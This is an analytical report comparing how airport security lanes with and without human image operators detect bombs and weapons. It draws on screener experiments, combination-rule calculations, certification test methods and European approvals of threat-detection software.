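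### Catching what the machine missed

The main argument for keeping an operator is that a person can take a second look at bags that raised no alarm. In 2022, among bombs that had raised no alarm, screeners missed 60% of those in trays and 82% of those in packed bags. They caught the rest, which would have passed in a lane without an operator, but they let through more bombs by overruling correct alarms than they caught this way.

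Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses to over-reliance on the machine. They may be right, but the bombs may also have been too hard to see with or without it. Checking how often the unaided group missed the same bombs would help separate these explanations, but the analysis of reliance covers only the two groups that had the machine. Each screener also saw only four bombs that the machine missed, so one very difficult image could shift the result considerably.

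Screeners did much better in a study published three years later. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 screeners from an international airport and analysed data from 99. Each screener judged 534 images, including 64 with bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives. The machine again flagged 48 of the 64 bombs (75%). Screeners could overrule its alarms, as before, but they found 90–93% of the bombs, depending on the group.

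They can only have reached those rates by finding bombs the machine had missed. Even if they had followed every true alarm, they would have needed to catch at least 60% of the 16 bombs that set off no alarm to reach 90% overall. The averages are slightly inflated because the researchers left out seven screeners with unusually low detection rates (and six who didn't finish), but seven out of more than a hundred can't account for such a difference.

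| | Huegli and colleagues, 2022 | Huegli and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs | Inside electronic devices | Not built into devices |
| Images that contained a bomb | 4.2% | 12% |
| Machine's hit rate | 75% | 75% |
| Alarms that were real | 12 of 46 (26%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| True alarms that screeners overruled | 42% in trays, 54% in bags | At most 13% |
| Unalarmed bombs that screeners missed | 60% in trays, 82% in bags | At most 40% |

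(The limits in the last column come from the group that did worst, which missed about six bombs. The first assumes that the machine had flagged all six, the second that it had flagged none of them.)

The bombs most likely explain the difference. In 2025 the screeners could look for the battery, detonator and wires, but in 2022 the electronic device around the bomb largely hid these parts, so the screeners had little to recognise and little basis for judging whether an alarm was true.

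The 2020 experiment supports this explanation, because each screener looked for both easy and hard targets with the same machine. Screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives but found 79–88% of the complete bombs. Even the group whose machine flagged only 21% of explosives found at least 79% of the bombs, so they must have caught at least 73% of the bombs that set off no alarm.

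But the 2025 screeners had other advantages. Bombs appeared almost three times as often as in 2022, which should have kept the screeners more alert. Most of the alarms were real, so following them usually helped. The two groups may also have differed in experience. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed.

Quoting a single figure for how much operators improve detection is therefore risky. Operators can catch most of a machine's misses when a bomb has visible parts, but they caught fewer than half when an electronic device hid those parts. Anyone calculating how many more threats would be missed without an operator has to state which kind of bomb they assume.

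### Alarms in the wrong place

The 2025 experiment mainly tested what happens when an explosives alarm distracts the operator from another threat. For example, the machine may put a frame around a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife. The operator correctly decides that the object isn't an explosive and may then pass the bag without searching the rest of the image. Researchers call such a misplaced alarm a miscue.

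Huegli and colleagues gave each of three groups of screeners 32 wrong alarms. For the first group, all were on harmless bags. For the second, all were on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. The third group had 16 of each. The screeners knew that both kinds of error could occur, but not how often.

Screeners in the second and third groups detected knives about 8 percentage points less often than those in the first. Gun detection fell less, probably because guns are larger and vary less in shape. The effect on knives was statistically small, and the experiment took place at only one airport, so the exact figure is uncertain. Huegli and colleagues still consider the effect a substantial security risk.

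The third group did no better with knives than the second, although it saw only half as many misplaced alarms. Huegli and colleagues suggest that people in the second group learned that a wrong alarm always meant there was a gun or a knife elsewhere in the bag. The third group couldn't rely on this rule, because a wrong alarm could also mean the bag was harmless. The rule would be even less reliable at an airport, where almost every false alarm is on a harmless bag.

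Other experiments have found larger effects. In an earlier baggage test by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, which Huegli and colleagues describe, students missed most of the targets when the alarm was in the wrong place. Software can mislead radiologists in the same way. But the students saw grey images, and the colours in modern X-ray images may help screeners notice a knife outside the area marked by the alarm.

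A misplaced alarm matters more if an operator may clear it on the screen, because the knife can then get through. If every alarmed bag goes to search, the searcher may well find the knife even though the machine marked the wrong place. Alarm-only viewing doesn't avoid the problem, because the operator can still clear the alarm.

### Software that marks guns and knives

All these experiments simulated explosives detection. There is less published evidence on how people work with APIDS, the software that looks for guns, knives and similar items.

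FHNW's *Artificial intelligence for more efficient airport security checks* (2024) describes simulator studies in which software put a red frame around suspicious items. The software helped airport screeners find prohibited items faster and more accurately. As the researchers expected, it helped only with the kinds of items they had trained it to find, which were knives, firearms and sharp tools. FHNW doesn't give the size of the improvement. Its main advice is to tell screeners exactly what the software can and can't detect.

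CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment to find out how much APIDS helps screeners when it marks a threat correctly, whether it makes them worse at finding threats that it misses, and whether they concentrate less when they have it. Eye-tracking can show whether a screener who missed a knife never looked at it, or looked at it and didn't recognise it. Telling screeners to search the whole image helps only in the first case.

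CASRA promised to share the results after analysing the data, but in July 2026 its list of publications still had no paper on the experiment. Until the results come out, there is little evidence on whether operators will reliably catch what APIDS misses.

### Search every alarm and view every image

The Swiss group has given much the same advice after each experiment on explosives alarms, to search alarmed bags and keep operators looking at the images. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) adds that screeners need clear instructions to inspect the whole image after an alarm, in case the bag contains something else.

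The first half of this advice has strong support. Screeners overruled many true alarms in 2018, 2020 and 2022, and direct search performed better in the one experiment that compared the two arrangements. According to CASRA, most countries with explosives detection for cabin bags already send alarmed bags straight to search.

Whether an airport can search every bag that triggers an alarm depends on its false alarm rate. CASRA calls it impractical to search 20% of all bags, but says simulations suggest that airports could search 5% without extra staff. Older machines, with false alarm rates of 6–20%, exceed that limit. Newer CT machines may stay below it, which would leave much less reason to let operators clear alarms.

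The evidence for continuing to view every image is more mixed. It is strong for guns and knives in lanes without APIDS, where only the operator looks for them at the image stage, and good for bombs with visible parts. It is weaker for bombs inside electronic devices. In 2022, screeners caught only 40% of those that set off no alarm when the devices were in trays, and 18% when they were in bags. Operators still catch some of these bombs, and the group puts detection first in its advice, but an airport that has to pay for the operators might weigh the evidence differently.

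CASRA sells training and certification software for screeners, so it would lose business if airports stopped employing them, and similar experiments by another group would be useful. However, CASRA has repeatedly published results in which its customers' staff did worse than a machine would have done alone, so it is very unlikely to have set out to make them look good.

### Rare bombs, flat images and bags that nobody views

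The experiments showed screeners far more threats than they would see at work, because otherwise there would have been too few to analyse. Bombs appeared in 4.2% of the images in 2022 and 12% in 2025. The rates CASRA gives for the 2020 experiment imply that about 8–9% of its images contained explosives. At airports, the figure is 1–2% with tests included and close to zero without them.

Huegli and colleagues expect that rarer threats would have made detection worse and the harm from misplaced alarms greater. If so, the experiments overstate how well operators perform at real checkpoints. Test images at those checkpoints lessen the effect of rarity by reminding operators that threats do turn up, but even with them, threats appear far less often than in the simulator.

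Another limitation is that in 2022 and 2025 the researchers chose the machine's hit rate, and image experts placed the frames by hand. The researchers based the 75% on the performance of real machines, but nobody measured whether a real machine would find 75% of those bombs. If real machines find fewer bombs inside electronic devices, the 2022 experiment overstates the machine's lead over the screeners. Choosing the misses by hand also leaves out any tendency of people and machines to fail on the same bags. If they do tend to fail together, a second look adds less than the experiments suggest, and if they fail on different bags, it adds more.

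The experiments also count a bomb as found once the screener clicks "not OK", before any searcher has opened the bag.

All the cabin-bag experiments with explosives alarms used flat images from one or two angles, whereas operators at CT scanners can rotate a three-dimensional image and look through it slice by slice. This probably helps them detect bombs. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) reports an experiment in which 51 hold-baggage screeners judged 256 images, half of them with a bomb. Those with three-dimensional images detected bombs substantially better than those with flat images of the same quality, especially in cluttered bags, and their false alarm rate was about the same. They had never worked with three-dimensional images on the job, so practice might improve their performance further. However, CASRA had earlier observed at airports with CT scanners that operators still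 seemed to have trouble telling explosives from harmless material.

None of the Swiss experiments on cabin bags tested a checkpoint where nobody views the bags the machine has passed. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) came closest, using a simulated subway checkpoint. In one of its three modes, the software hid every image it judged safe, and participants checked only the rest. This is alarm-only viewing, although Zhou calls it "automated decision", the term the Swiss group uses for direct search of alarms. The participants were students, only 18 of whom provided usable data, and 30% of the images contained a prohibited item.

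Zhou compared detection only in the other two modes, arguing that hiding images changes the operator's task too much for a fair comparison. In the simpler mode, the software labelled each bag "danger" or "safe" and the participant could overrule it. Together they achieved a *d*′ about 70% higher than the software alone when 70% of its verdicts were correct, but only 11% higher when 90% were correct. Zhou concludes that people add less as the software approaches their own ability. This makes sense, but the reported gains are probably too high, because Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the software and so removed a case in which a person might have made the result worse.

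Zhou reports only participants' opinions of the mode that hid images. Those whose software was right 70% of the time found the mode unacceptable and felt they had to check every "safe" bag themselves. Those whose software was right 90% of the time rated it the highest of the three modes, although it would still have hidden three of the 30 prohibited items in every hundred bags.

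## Calculating what each arrangement would catch

We can calculate roughly what each of the four machine-assisted arrangements would have caught from the measurements in the 2022 Swiss experiment, in which screeners looked for bombs inside electronic devices. We need to calculate this because none of the Swiss experiments compared all four directly.

### The combination rules

Suppose the machine alarms on a share *m* of the bombs. The operator upholds a share *u* of those alarms, and also spots a share *s* of the bombs that set off no alarm. Then

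hit rate = *mu* + (1 − *m*)*s*

The first term covers bombs that the machine found and the operator confirmed, and the second covers bombs that the machine missed and the operator found. Together, the two terms describe on-screen alarm resolution. The other arrangements take away one or both of the operator's powers, which sets *u* to 1, *s* to 0, or both.

| Arrangement | Who can send a bag to search | Hit rate |
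|---|---|---|
| On-screen alarm resolution | The operator, who knows the machine's verdict | *mu* + (1 − *m*)*s* |
| Direct search of alarms | Either of them | *m* + (1 − *m*)*s* |
| Alarm-only viewing | Only both together | *mu* |
| Operator-free screening | The machine alone | *m* |

The same formulas give the false alarm rate if *m*, *u* and *s* stand for the shares of harmless bags instead of bombs.

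Doctors face the same choice when they combine two tests for a disease. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call the two basic rules OR ("believe the positive") and AND ("believe the negative"). Compared with using the machine alone, letting either the machine or the operator flag a bag (OR) raises both hits and false alarms, while requiring both to flag it (AND) lowers them.

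### The 2022 rates, worked through

The machine in that experiment alarmed on 75% of bombs and 9% of harmless items. Huegli and colleagues measured what the screeners did next:

| What the screeners did | Electronics outside bags | Electronics inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld a true alarm | 58% | 46% |
| Spotted a bomb that set off no alarm | 40% | 18% |
| Upheld a false alarm | 13% | 8% |
| Flagged a harmless item that set off no alarm | 9% | 3% |

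Of 100 bombs in electronics outside bags, the machine alarms on 75 and misses 25. The operator upholds 58% of the alarms, which is 43.5 bombs, and spots 40% of the misses, which is 10. On-screen alarm resolution therefore flags 53.5 bombs. Direct search flags 85, because it keeps all 75 alarms and adds the operator's 10. Alarm-only viewing flags 43.5, and operator-free screening flags the machine's 75.

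| Bombs flagged out of 100 | Electronics outside bags | Electronics inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search of alarms | 75 + 10 = 85 | 75 + 4.5 = 79.5 |
| Operator-free screening | 75 | 75 |
| On-screen alarm resolution | 43.5 + 10 = 53.5 | 34.5 + 4.5 = 39 |
| Alarm-only viewing | 43.5 | 34.5 |

For false alarms, take 1,000 harmless items. The machine alarms on 90 and passes 910.

| Harmless items flagged out of 1,000 | Electronics outside bags | Electronics inside bags |
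|---|---|---|
| Direct search of alarms | 90 + 81.9 = 171.9 | 90 + 27.3 = 117.3 |
| Operator-free screening | 90 | 90 |
| On-screen alarm resolution | 11.7 + 81.9 = 93.6 | 7.2 + 27.3 = 34.5 |
| Alarm-only viewing | 11.7 | 7.2 |

The chart shows the hit rates, rounded to whole bombs.

```
Bombs flagged out of 100 (one block = 5 bombs)

Electronics outside bags
Direct search of alarms      █████████████████ 85
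Operator-free screening      ███████████████ 75
On-screen alarm resolution   ███████████ 54
Alarm-only viewing           █████████ 44

Electronics inside bags
Direct search of alarms      ████████████████ 80
Operator-free screening      ███████████████ 75
On-screen alarm resolution   ████████ 39
Alarm-only viewing           ███████ 35
```

On these numbers, removing an operator who may overrule alarms means catching 21 more bombs in every 100 when the electronics are outside the bags, and 36 more when they are inside. Removing an operator who only takes a second look means catching 10 fewer with the electronics outside and 4.5 fewer with them inside. Alarm-only viewing, which cabin checkpoints are now adopting, catches the fewest bombs whether the electronics are outside or inside.

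We can compare only the on-screen figures with what the screeners actually did. The screeners' measured hit rates were about 50% and 40%, close to the calculated 54% and 39%.

The second look requires many more searches per threat than the machine's alarms do. In the earlier example of 100 threats among ten million bags, the machine's alarms led to about 12,000 searches for each threat flagged. With electronics outside bags, the second look flags 10 more threats but adds roughly 819,000 searches, or 82,000 per additional threat. This comparison is a little unfair to the operators, because they were also looking for guns and knives, and some of the harmless items they flagged must have looked like weapons.

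### Why overruling does so much damage

On-screen alarm resolution gives fewer false alarms than direct search, but perhaps it is equally good at telling threats from harmless items and only more cautious about flagging them. Comparing the sensitivity index *d*′ for the two can test this, because *d*′ stays the same when only the threshold for flagging an item changes.

The machine alone has a *d*′ of *z*(75%) − *z*(9%) = 0.67 + 1.34, or about 2.0. Direct search and alarm-only viewing have a *d*′ between 2.0 and 2.1, so they differ from the machine mostly in how they trade hits against false alarms. On-screen alarm resolution is worse at telling bombs from harmless items, with a *d*′ of 1.4 when electronics are outside bags and 1.5 when they are inside.

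(The measure *d*ₐ, which Sterchi and colleagues prefer, puts direct search first at 1.9, then operator-free screening at 1.8, alarm-only viewing at 1.3–1.5 and on-screen alarm resolution at 1.0–1.1. The order of the first three depends on the measure, but on-screen alarm resolution comes last on both.)

How much could an operator have added? Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best possible result when a person combines their own judgement with a yes-or-no alarm. A good approximation is

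*d*′(combined) = √(*d*′ₕ² + *d*′ₐ² − 0.3 *d*′ₕ*d*′ₐ)

where *d*′ₕ is the person's own sensitivity and *d*′ₐ here is the alarm's. Two equally good detectors with a *d*′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. But if the machine has a *d*′ of 2 and the person a *d*′ of 1, even perfect teamwork gets them only to about 2.06. The screeners were close to that second case. Their own *d*′ was about 1.0–1.1 on items without an alarm and 1.3 on items with one. So they had very little to gain by overruling the machine, and a lot to lose.

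To get the most from the machine, a screener should flag an alarmed bag on much weaker evidence than a bag without an alarm. An alarm multiplies the odds of a bomb by 0.75/0.09, or 8.3, and the absence of one multiplies them by 0.25/0.91, or 0.27. The first multiplier is about 30 times the second, so the screener should require about 30 times stronger evidence from the image to flag a bag without an alarm than to flag one with an alarm. Meyer and Kuchar's formulas, applied to the screeners' actual rates, give a factor of only about 1.3 with electronics outside bags and 1.4 with them inside.

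These factors are rough, because they come from group averages and assume bell-shaped distributions, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by rounding. It fits the older experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, in which people usually gave good alarms too little weight and useless ones too much. It also counts against the idea that screeners missed the unalarmed bombs because they relied on the machine. If they wanted nearly the same evidence with or without an alarm, they weren't relying on it much, and they more likely couldn't recognise the bombs.

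### If operators behave differently

The calculation takes the screeners' behaviour under one arrangement and carries it over to the others. People may not behave so consistently.

Under alarm-only viewing, operators see far fewer images and could study each for longer. Threats would also be about eight times as common among those images, though still only one in 12,000 in the example. To catch as many bombs as they would under on-screen alarm resolution, operators would have to uphold 71% of true alarms instead of 58% with electronics outside bags, and 52% instead of 46% with electronics inside. Improvements of that size seem possible, but to match operator-free screening they would have to uphold every true alarm.

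Direct search is less affected by changes in operators' behaviour. If operators became careless because the machine's alarms went to search anyway, the hit rate could fall no lower than 75%. The false alarm rate might also be lower than calculated. Hättenschwiler and colleagues compared direct search with on-screen alarm resolution in practice and found only slightly more false alarms with direct search, whereas in the calculation they nearly double for electronics outside bags and more than triple for electronics inside. This is weak evidence at most, because they used different bombs and a different simulated machine.

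The type of bomb matters more than either of these. With the bombs that Huegli and colleagues used in 2025, which had visible parts, on-screen alarm resolution and direct search would each flag at least 90 in 100. Operator-free screening would still flag 75, and alarm-only viewing would flag between 65 and 75.

So whether an operator with the power to overrule is better than none depends on the bomb, but direct search ranks first and alarm-only viewing last whatever the bomb.

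### Guns and knives

The machine in these examples looks only for explosives, so *m* is close to zero for a gun or a knife. Operator-free screening and alarm-only viewing would catch a weapon only when the machine happened to alarm on something else in the same bag.

This can reverse the result. Suppose operators find 80% of guns and knives, which is an invented figure. With electronics outside bags, on-screen alarm resolution then catches more threats in total than operator-free screening if over 21% of all threats are guns and knives. With electronics inside bags, the figure is 31%. (Counting threats like this treats a knife as equal to a bomb, which few people would accept.)

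Adding APIDS, the software that looks for weapons, closes the gap to the extent that it detects them. But the OR rule applies to two machines as well as to a machine and a person. If APIDS flagged 5% of harmless bags, independently of the explosives alarms, the two together would flag 1 − 0.91 × 0.95, or nearly 14%, of harmless bags.

### The search has to succeed

To get the share of bombs that are actually stopped, every hit rate above needs multiplying by the chance that the search succeeds.

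If that chance is the same for every arrangement, the ranking doesn't change. If it is 80% and electronics are outside bags, direct search stops 68 bombs in 100, operator-free screening 60, on-screen alarm resolution 43 and alarm-only viewing 35.

But the chance may well differ. A searcher who gets an image with a frame around the suspicious object knows where to start, while one who gets a go/no-go signal knows only that something in the bag set off the machine. The National Research Council's *Human Factors* (1999) points out that staff with such equipment have no part in deciding whether there is an alarm but still have to resolve it. It also describes wiping a bag or passing a wand over it for traces of explosive as "a human function of uncertain reliability". Searchers may also get careless after opening thousands of harmless bags, and operator-free screening gives them far more alarms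 to search than alarm-only viewing does.

Searchers would have to do quite a bit worse without an image before operator-free screening lost its lead over on-screen alarm resolution. If they find 80% of bombs with an image, they would have to find fewer than 57% without one when the bombs are in electronics outside bags, or fewer than 42% when the electronics are inside bags. The loss is also avoidable, because a scanner can show the searcher where the alarm was even if nobody used the image to decide whether to search.

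The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Architectures* (1999) gives an example in which 100 test bombs go through hold baggage screening, with rates that the panel made up for illustration. Passenger profiling misses five bombs and the machine misses five more. The machine alarms on the other 90, but the operator, hurried and facing thousands of false alarms, clears 36 of those bags. In all, 46 bombs get through, most of them because the operator cleared the bag.

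The panel then added a test for traces of explosive on every alarmed bag, with an 80% chance of success. The test catches 28 of the 36 bombs that the operator would have cleared, reducing the total that gets through to 18. If we remove the operator and use only the trace test on the 90 alarmed bombs, it misses 18, and 28 get through in total. That is worse than using both, but much better than letting the operator clear bags from the image alone.

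### How good a machine makes the second look redundant

The second look adds (1 − *m*)*s* to the hit rate, so it matters less as the machine improves.

| Machine's hit rate | Bombs added per 100, electronics outside bags | Bombs added per 100, electronics inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 9 |
| 75% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 4 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 2 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An operator's check always adds something, but it catches fewer than one extra bomb in 100 once the machine catches more than 97.5% of bombs in electronics outside bags, or about 94% of those inside. Even these figures may overstate the operator's contribution, because the few bombs that a very good machine misses could be unusually hard for people to spot as well, and operators tend to check less carefully when a machine rarely fails.

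Letting operators overrule the machine becomes harmful at a much lower machine hit rate. On-screen alarm resolution catches more threats than operator-free screening only if the machine's hit rate is below *s*/(*s* + 1 − *u*), which is 49% with electronics outside bags and 25% with them inside. The machines that Huegli and colleagues describe have hit rates of 75–90%, well above both thresholds.

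An airport might also get the benefit of the second look by lowering the machine's alarm threshold. If the machine keeps its *d*′ of 2.0, a setting that catches 85% of bombs would flag about 16% of harmless items. Direct search of alarms catches the same 85% and flags 17%. For electronics inside bags, both approaches flag just under 12%. So for these bombs, a lower threshold could have achieved as much as the screeners' second look.

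This result supports removing the operator, but it depends on a theoretical curve. A real machine may miss some bombs at any usable setting, and then lowering the threshold would only add false alarms. Lowering it also would not help detect guns or knives.

### Shared blind spots

If people and machines struggle with the same bombs, the operator's average hit rate is a poor guide to how often the operator will catch the bombs that matter, those the machine has already missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states the general rule for medical tests: when two tests tend to agree more often than chance would predict, the second is less sensitive among the cases the first one missed.

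Suppose an operator finds 40% of all bombs and the machine finds 75%. If their errors are independent, the operator finds 40% of the 25 bombs that the machine misses, which is 10. If the errors are correlated, the number of bombs added per 100 is

100 × [(1 − *m*)*h* − *ρ*√(*m*(1 − *m*)*h*(1 − *h*))]

where *h* is the operator's hit rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of results on bombs. A correlation of 0.25 cuts the gain from 10 bombs to fewer than 5. At 0.47 the gain is zero, because every bomb that the operator can find is one that the machine has found already. A negative correlation would increase it, up to all 25.

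Fanshawe and colleagues show that assuming independence can badly overstate how much two tests find together. Their patients took the same test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the results had been independent, counting a positive from either test would have found 99%. But the second test missed the same patient as the first, so the pair still found only nine of the ten. Ten cancers is a very small sample, and a repeated test would miss more of the same cases than a person and a machine would. Still, the result is a good reason to check whether misses are independent before multiplying miss rates together.

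Researchers commonly assume independence anyway, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, because it makes the mathematics simpler and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another. Security researchers have known about the problem since at least 1996, when *Addressing the dependency problem in access security system architecture design* offered a way to measure the dependence between two screening devices and its effect on false alarms and misses, in order to judge whether a second device is worth buying.

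The worked comparison avoids part of this problem because the 40% and 18% are hit rates on only the bombs that set off no alarm. However, image experts, not a real machine, determined which bombs those were.

### An adversary who learns

All these hit rates are averages over a set of test bombs. An average is a good guide if threats turn up at random, like faults on a production line, but attackers choose what they bring, and the *Evaluation of Architectures* expects them to adapt to the equipment they face.

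If a machine catches 90% of one type of threat and 30% of another, and three quarters of the test items are of the first type, its average hit rate is 75%. But an adversary who has learned which type it handles badly can use that type and face a hit rate of only 30%. Fixed software makes this worse because it has the same weakness in every lane, every day, until the maker updates it.

This strengthens the case for a second look. An operator who catches 40% of the threats the machine misses adds 10 points to the average hit rate, but raises the rate for the weak type from 30% to 58%. Operators also vary, and an adversary can't know who will be looking at the screen or how alert they will be.

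Operators are predictable too. They miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, as they are at every airport, and the 2022 and 2025 experiments suggest that screeners as a group have trouble detecting the same kind of bomb. If the machine also misses that kind, the operator adds very little where it matters most. With the 18% detection rate from the packed bags, adding an operator raises the rate for the weak type only to 43%.

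Screening can also be unpredictable without anyone looking at images. If staff searched a random 10% of the bags that the machine passed, and searches always succeeded, the detection rate for the weak type would rise from 30% to 37%, whatever the adversary had learned about the software. But this would roughly double the number of searches.

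## What certification tests measure and what the rules allow

The 75% hit rate in these calculations comes from researchers, because governments keep the tests' pass marks and the hit rates of real machines secret. The test methods are partly public, though, and they show how much an airport can learn from a certificate if it wants to screen without an image operator.

### What a machine has to do to pass

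*Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009) gives the most detailed public outline of certification requirements, covering US rules for CT scanners that screen hold baggage. It leaves out the secret figures, and the TSA may have changed the requirements since.

The machine's hit rate has to exceed a threshold, *x*, in each of a fixed set of explosive categories, and its average across the categories has to exceed a higher threshold, *y*. Its false alarm rate has to stay below a third threshold, *z*, and it has to screen at least 450 bags an hour.

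To check this, the government's Transportation Security Laboratory keeps two sets of packed bags, one with a single threat in each bag and one with no threats. It runs both sets through the machine and counts the alarms. It preserves the bags so that it can test every manufacturer's machine on the same ones.

The hit rate must reach *x* in each category and *y* on average across categories. If *x* were 70% and *y* were 85% (both invented figures), a machine could pass with hit rates just above 70% in half the categories and 100% in the other half. Attackers can choose a weak category, so *x* matters more than *y*. The hit rate for each category is itself an average over its test bags, and some explosives in the category may be harder to detect than others.

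Chance also affects whether a machine passes. If a category had 100 test bags and the machine needed more than 80 hits, a machine with a true hit rate of 75% would pass about one time in ten, and one with a true rate of 85% would fail about as often. The actual number of bags per category isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how precise the results are.

Certification tests do not include the people who resolve alarms. This matters little for operator-free screening, because the machine's hit rate is also the lane's hit rate until the search begins. But where operators view only the images that trigger alarms and may clear those alarms from the image, as they may with hold baggage in the United States, the certified rate is only an upper limit on the lane's hit rate. In the 2022 Swiss experiment, screeners upheld only about half of the true alarms.

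The speed test also doesn't show whether staff could keep up with the alarms, because the laboratory measures speed on the harmless bags without waiting for anyone to resolve an alarm. Manufacturers are allowed to reach the required 450 bags an hour by running several scanners side by side. The manufacturer GE obtained certification for X-ray diffraction scanners that were too slow for airports to use.

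### Test bags and passengers' bags

The laboratory's bags have to last, so they contain none of the fragile, perishable or valuable items found in real suitcases. Food is a known cause of false alarms, so a machine may well give more false alarms at an airport than it did in the test.

The false alarm limit may also exclude some bags that go to search. If the software finds an area that the X-rays may not have penetrated, the bag goes straight to search. Martz and Crawford count these cases separately from ordinary alarms and report no limit on them. A machine could therefore meet the limit and still send more bags to search than an airport planned for.

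Airports cannot repeat the certification test because the test bags never leave the laboratory. Manufacturers and airports run other checks when a scanner leaves the factory and when it arrives on site. But Martz and Crawford report that the committee whose work they drew on heard no evidence that hit rates in the field match those from certification. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) requires an acceptance test for each installed machine and routine testing afterwards.

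### Europe's standard for guns and knives

European airports may install new security equipment only if it has an "EU Stamp" from the European Commission or one pending, with some exceptions for equipment that a national authority has approved. The Commission bases its decision on tests that national laboratories carry out for the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European states. These rules have applied to APIDS since 2023.

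The European Commission created three standards for APIDS that year. The public text requires only that the software detect prohibited items in baggage and raise an alarm. The pass marks and the list of items are in a separate decision, C(2015) 8005, which the Commission doesn't publish.

By 28 July 2026, ECAC (2026) had listed software from two developers:

| Developer | Scanners | Standard | First listed | Approved software versions |
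|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeTrue | Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT | 1 | 7 January 2026 | 41.11.0 |
| Smiths Detection | HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, including Model S | 1 | 10 April 2026 | 20-72-11 and 20-78-41 |

No product had reached Standard 2 or 3. Each approval covers particular software versions on particular scanners, with trays specified by part number, and names a document that sets out how staff are to use the system. An airport that changes the software, scanner, trays or procedure therefore can't assume that its APIDS is still certified. Small changes don't always require a full new evaluation, though. In May 2026 the group that manages the tests accepted a change to the Smiths system as not affecting detection.

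Both developers had national approvals first. According to Smiths Detection, the Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator, NCTV, approved its software in October 2024 after tests by the research organisation TNO. The software had to meet Standard 1 and additional Dutch detection requirements. SeeTrue (2025) reported Dutch approval the following April, also after tests at TNO. Smiths also obtained German approval before ECAC listed its product.

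The extra Dutch requirements suggest that at least one government wanted more than Standard 1 requires. Neither set of requirements is public, so it's hard to say what was missing. Smiths Detection mentions "an extensive list of prohibited items" but doesn't give the list. CASRA surveyed ten developers for its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) and found that essentially all their products could detect guns, knives and other sharp objects, and many could also detect gun parts, ammunition or tools. The standard may require less than this.

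This matters most in a lane where nobody views the images that raise no alarm. If a prohibited item isn't on the list behind Standard 1, the software may not be designed to detect it, and without an alarm no person will check the image.

### Published results for gun and knife software

Since the official test results are secret, the public figures come from manufacturers and researchers, and they are old. The CASRA survey included hit rates or false alarm rates from only three of the ten companies, and two of those three had last updated their answers in 2021.

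| Developer | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuctech | 85–98% | Under 5% |
| Rapiscan | Guns and blunt objects at least 90%, grenades at least 85%, knives at least 80% | Under 10% |
| Smiths Detection | "At least comparable to human operators" | Under 10% |

Each company tested its own software on its own images, so the rates can't be compared. Of the two developers ECAC has since listed, SeeTrue gave no rates and Smiths gave no number for its hit rate. CASRA, which also had answers it couldn't publish, put the average false alarm rate below 5% and expected it to fall.

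Even 5% would use up the searches that CASRA thinks airports could manage without extra staff, before counting any explosives alarms. That may be one reason developers are promoting alarm-only viewing instead of operator-free screening. With alarm-only viewing, an operator can clear false gun and knife alarms.

*Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019) describes a TSA-funded project in which researchers packed bags with weapons and bottles of liquid, scanned them on one model of two-view scanner, and marked the threats by hand. They used 70% of the images to train neural networks, 10% to tune them and 20% to test them.

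They scored the networks by average precision. Precision is the share of the software's boxes that correctly mark a threat, and recall is the share of threats that it finds. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect score is 1. A box counted as correct only if it had the right label and overlapped the threat closely enough.

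These are the results for the network that they recommended as the best compromise between accuracy and speed:

| Threat | Different items | Images | Average precision, each view scored separately | Average precision, a find in either view counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 62 | 3,480 | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| Sharp objects | 40 | 3,484 | 0.786 | 0.935 |
| Blunt objects | 10 | 3,366 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
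| Liquids | 70 | 3,456 | 0.976 | 0.994 |

The network took about a quarter of a second per bag, far less than an operator needs. But its average precision of 0.98 doesn't mean that it finds 98% of guns, and the score is a poor guide to false alarms at an airport, because every image in the collection came from a bag with a threat. Almost all bags at an airport are harmless, so a much smaller share of the network's alarms would be correct there.

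The TSA also tested prototypes with the networks built in. Liang and colleagues call the results promising but give no figures.

### New scanners, new objects and real luggage

The high score for blunt objects is less impressive given that there were only ten of them, with an average of 337 images each. Liang and colleagues kept the two views of a scan together when they divided the images, but they don't describe keeping any items out of training. The network had almost certainly seen the same ten objects before the test, and often similar bags too, since the researchers reused each bag with small changes to its contents. The test therefore measured how well the network recognised familiar objects in new scans, and the network might have done worse on a hammer of a different design.

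It also doesn't show how well the software would work on another scanner. Developers told CASRA that their products generally needed no special calibration between machines of the same model. But some products worked only with the scanner they were built for, and others needed tuning before they could be used with another model. CASRA expected regulators to require separate certification for each type of machine, and the combinations on ECAC's list fit that expectation. Neither CASRA nor Liang and colleagues report hit rates before and after software moved to a new scanner, so we don't know how much the rate would fall without tuning.

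Developers need hundreds or thousands of images to train software to recognise a new type of prohibited item. Some create them by inserting a picture of a weapon into a scan of a harmless bag, which is quicker than packing real weapons. CASRA warns that the software may then learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the weapon. Such software could do well on edited test images but worse on real luggage.

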